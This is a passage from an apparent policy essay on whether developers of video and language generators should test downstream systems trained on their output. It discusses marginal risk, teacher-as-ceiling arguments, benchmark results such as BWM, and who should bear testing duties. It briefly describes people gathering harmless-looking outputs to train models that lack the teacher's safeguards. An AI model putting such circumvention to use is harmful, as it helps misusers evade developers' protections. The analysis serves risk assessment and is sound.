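None of these laws clearly requires a developer to test systems trained on its generator's output. Several arguments bear on whether developers should run such tests anyway. Most come from wider debates about AI misuse, and few of the people who made them had training data in mind.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

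The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety testing focuses too much on the model. They reason that the harm an output causes depends on who uses it, for what purpose and against which defenses, and that examining a model alone leaves out this context. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can establish whether a model is safe by looking only at the model.

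Their clearest example is a phishing email, which may look like any other message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails. The same reasoning applies to training data. A picture of a truck in fog could help train a delivery company's cameras or a weapon's cameras, and nothing in the picture shows which.

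This could be a reason to test generators more widely or to rely less on such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations partly support both. They don't expect adversarial testing to settle whether someone can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes." But they want it to continue as an early warning of what attackers can achieve, with testers building better attack pipelines for this purpose. A test that included a system trained on the generator's output would fit that aim, although the essay's main examples all concern direct outputs.

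They would also give this work to third parties, because a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous pipelines made of harmless answers. A developer that finds a dangerous answer can train the model not to give it, but one that finds such a pipeline may have no fix and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the product or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right for open-weight generators in particular. Once people have downloaded one, its developer can't monitor what they do with it, so the decision to release it may be the developer's last chance to act on a test result.

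Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. So laboratory tests of the finished downstream system can also mislead. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in November 2026, called for a broad range of defenses, with more emphasis on society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The three researchers also plan frequent tests of the most that AI can do on long, messy tasks, so their skepticism about model safety hasn't led them to oppose testing.

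*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts safety engineers, who usually assess a system in the conditions where it will operate, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, with researchers who study the most capable AI models and usually look at risks that don't depend on one application. Both approaches could miss a robot trained on a video model's clips. Testing the video model doesn't test the robot, and an engineer can assess the robot only if its builder asks.

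Kaunismaa and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that developers' safety frameworks should explicitly address people who use harmless requests to collect training data for an unguarded model. They wrote in January 2026 that no framework did so, and that most of what the frameworks described was protection against attacks on a model's interface or theft of its weights.

### The teacher's score as a ceiling

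A defender of current practice could answer that direct tests already cover the training route. A student learns by imitating its teacher, so it rarely does better, and the teacher's score on the developer's tests is therefore an upper limit on what any student can do. Michael Kratsios of the White House accepted part of this argument when he said that Chinese copies don't match the full capabilities of American models.

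*Solving Without Stopping* (2026), a study of small language models that trained on their own attempts with a teacher's guidance, found two such limits. First, the students performed worse than their teacher, and the gap was larger for smaller students. Second, in all 27 combinations of training route, model size and test, the trained student's success rate on a single attempt was lower than the share of problems it had solved at least once in many attempts before training. The range of problems the students could solve hardly changed.

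That second limit still allows a large gain. A student with a 10% chance of solving each problem would solve about 88% of them at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.9²⁰). Training could then raise its single-attempt score from 10% to almost 88% without exceeding the limit. Someone who needs a dependable system may care more about that improvement than about solving new kinds of problems.

A student can also outperform its teacher if it learns from additional sources. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and a teacher's probabilities for each next word. One teacher was less than half the student's size, had trained on less text, and averaged 37.8% on 15 tests. The student averaged 40.1% without a teacher and about half a percentage point more with this one, a relative gain of 1.3%. However,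 the student became slightly worse at predicting text, and Lu and Liu reported the best of six mixtures for each measure. Their result is an exception to the ceiling, but it gives little reason to fear that weak generators will produce very capable students.

The ceiling argument has a bigger problem with video models, such as the one Jang and colleagues used in DreamGen, because a generator that can't fly or grasp has no flying or grasping score to serve as a ceiling.

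*BWM* (2026) presents a world model for robot learning and compares several generators on two simulated tasks from the WorldArena benchmark. Each generator supplied 25 attempts per task to train the same robot policy, π0.5, which the researchers then tested 100 times on each task.

| Training data for the policy | Adjusting a bottle | Clicking a bell |
|---|---|---|
| None for these tasks | 2% | 5% |
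| Wan 2.2 | 15% | 41% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% |
| WoW | 45% | 71% |
| BWM | 98% | 91% |
| "Real" data | 77% | 66% |

The policy trained on BWM's output did better than the one trained on "real" data, which here probably means recordings from the simulator. This is only weak evidence that generated data can be better than recordings, because the tasks were simple and the developers were testing their own model. The differences between generators are more informative. The policy's average score ranged from 14% to 94.5% depending on which generator supplied the data, and no direct test of the policy's starting ability would have predicted that range.

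Filtering with an outside check can also raise the limit on what a model can learn from generated text, and *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes such filtering as a highly reliable way to make training data. In Yi and colleagues' theory, the verifier only accepts or rejects each example, so 10,000 decisions can add at most 10,000 bits of information, or 1.25 kilobytes. Even this small amount can make a student model better than its generator, although a biased verifier limits the gain.

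*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) measured the benefit of such checks in programming. Models trained on solutions that passed automatic tests scored 3 percentage points higher than models trained on failing solutions to the same problems. The gain may have been modest partly because the checks were weak. In a sample of Python problems, the results of AI-written tests agreed only weakly with those of expert-written tests, apparently because the AI-written tests often didn't cover the whole problem.

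Another reply is that students may lack their teacher's safeguards, which Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep. The teacher's ability could still be a ceiling, but this affects which version of the teacher a developer has to test. Suppose a model scores 80% on dangerous questions without safeguards and 5% with them. A student trained on its permitted answers might well score above 5%, so only 80% is a plausible upper limit. A direct test without safeguards is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the worst case for language models, but there may be no comparable test for video models.

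### Whether other data would do as well

Some argue that developers should count only the harm a generator adds to what people could do without it, which is small when good substitutes exist. Even if a generator's output can be used to train a dangerous system, someone without access to the generator might train the same system on real footage, simulator output or clips from an open-weight model.

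This argument applies the principle of marginal risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for judging releases. They and their colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software flaws automatically but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. They published these judgments by 2024, and the first may not hold for current models. But the contrast shows that marginal risk can differ between uses of the same technology.

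Some generators have good substitutes. The Russian drone group had real combat footage, and DreamGen mostly used an open video model. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that the gap has narrowed considerably. It cites a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting on which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model in August 2025.

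The strength of the argument depends on how scarce real data is. In the Dutch vehicle study, generated pictures helped most when real photographs were scarcest and there were no simulator renderings. But a generator can't make up for every shortage. Tran gives the example of a jet engine or chemical plant, whose sensor readings belong to industrial companies. A general-purpose generator probably adds most when its user has little real data but its developer had plenty, which is more likely for common objects filmed from unusual angles than for secret machinery.

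The replaceability argument is also weaker when many developers rely on it. If each new open-weight model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful project by 2 percentage points, every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but ten releases raise the chance by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues accept this in their gpt-oss study and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

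### Whether data is the main obstacle

Another argument for leaving the training route out of evaluations is that a harmful project needs more than training data. A drone needs parts, a laboratory needs materials, and both need people who know how to use them. If those are harder to get than training data, making the data easier to get won't cause much more harm.

CSIS makes the general case by comparing each actor to someone on a partly built ladder. For example, AI can write propaganda but can't supply an audience that trusts it. CSIS also describes an experiment in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The project required specialized models, expert staff and extensive laboratory screening, so generating candidates was only a small part of the work. In its drone study, Anthropic likewise expects access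 to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

A simple calculation shows what this does and doesn't establish. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of building the trained system it needs and, if it succeeds, a 5% chance of managing everything else. Its overall chance is

0.20 × 0.05 = 1%.

If generated data raises the first figure to 80%, the overall chance quadruples to 4%. The other obstacles still keep the risk low, but if a hundred such groups exist, the expected number of successes rises from one to four.

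Some people may lack mainly data. A security agency with thousands of cameras already has the hardware for surveillance and may need only better recognition software. Hacking has few physical obstacles, because whole operations can take place online. The bottleneck argument is therefore much stronger for biology than for hacking or for states that already have the equipment.

Kapoor and colleagues advise continuing the analysis after finding a bottleneck. They were writing about obstacles to beneficial uses such as new medicines, but the advice also applies to harmful uses. If a lack of materials stops people from building a weapon, governments have good reason to keep those materials hard to get and to watch for signs that they are becoming easier to get. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials,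 which would help regardless of how anyone had trained their software.

### Whether there are too many uses to test

A video model's output could help train robots, cars, cameras and systems nobody has thought of yet. To test how useful it is for this, a developer has to choose a use, train a system on the output and measure what that system can do. Testing 20 uses with three kinds of downstream system and three amounts of data takes 180 training runs, or 540 if researchers do each run three times to see how much the results vary by chance. A developer could reasonably object that it can't finish that many runs before every release.

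Robotics researchers already do a smaller version of this for ordinary tasks. Shang and colleagues did it for WorldArena, and Jang and colleagues did it for the DreamGen benchmark. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* lists several more projects that judge generated video by the success of a robot trained on it.

Some tests avoid having to train a policy. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) converts generated videos into robot movements, either by tracking a human hand in the video or by inferring the robot's joint movements, and runs them in a simulator. This shows whether a clip contains a workable way to do the task, but not what a policy would learn from thousands of clips or whether that policy could handle a new scene.

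These projects show that people can measure capability transfer from a video model, but not that a few tests can predict the results of all the others. In the BWM comparison, the policy trained on RoboMaster's output clicked the bell in 68% of attempts but adjusted the bottle in only 7%. Someone who had tested only one task would have badly misjudged the other.

Direct tests can't cover every case either, since nobody can ask a language model every dangerous question. Developers choose examples that seem important and accept that the results are incomplete. The number of possible uses is therefore a weak argument against testing, although it does mean that a clean result doesn't prove safety.

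### Who should bear the duty

The builder of a downstream system chooses its task, knows where it will operate and can test the finished product. Safety regulation usually applies at this stage. Tran notes that American regulators of aviation, medical devices and nuclear power each cover some products that may soon rely on world models.

Testing rules may miss problems that come from the generator, some of which may appear only when the system acts. According to Tran, the US Defense Department's manual for testing AI-enabled systems requires tests under adversarial conditions but doesn't address whether the simulated world a system trained in was trustworthy.

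The larger problem is that a duty on the builder can help prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse. A company that makes surgical robots will submit them for approval, but a group that wants to attack people won't. This is the best reason to give the generator's developer some responsibility. The developer is easier to find, profits from the generator and can test it before anyone else has access.

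Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position in their 2024 essay. They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of harmful use because they profit from beneficial use, but see no legal means of enforcing this. They propose that anyone who hosts a model should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They cite the "least cost avoider" principle, under which the law assigns a duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Monitoring would probably work less well for training data than for direct misuse, because requests for training data can look ordinary.

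In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan focus more on the drawbacks of restrictions. They think governments need a stronger justification when they act on harm that hasn't yet occurred, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. Preventing companies from releasing generators could do all three. However, they see voluntary testing before release as a relatively mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. Their objections therefore apply much more strongly to banning a generator than to testing what it can train.

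Restricting generated data could also hinder beneficial uses. Tran describes a world model that produces surgical videos to train robots, because real footage of operations is scarce. Developers of self-driving cars want scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. It wants to counter unauthorized distillation without making its service worse for legitimate users.

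That is hard to achieve when harmful customers are rare. Suppose a million customers request training data and 100 of them intend to cause harm. A filter that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 90 harmful customers and 9,999 harmless ones. Real filters might do worse, because both groups can ask for the same pictures.
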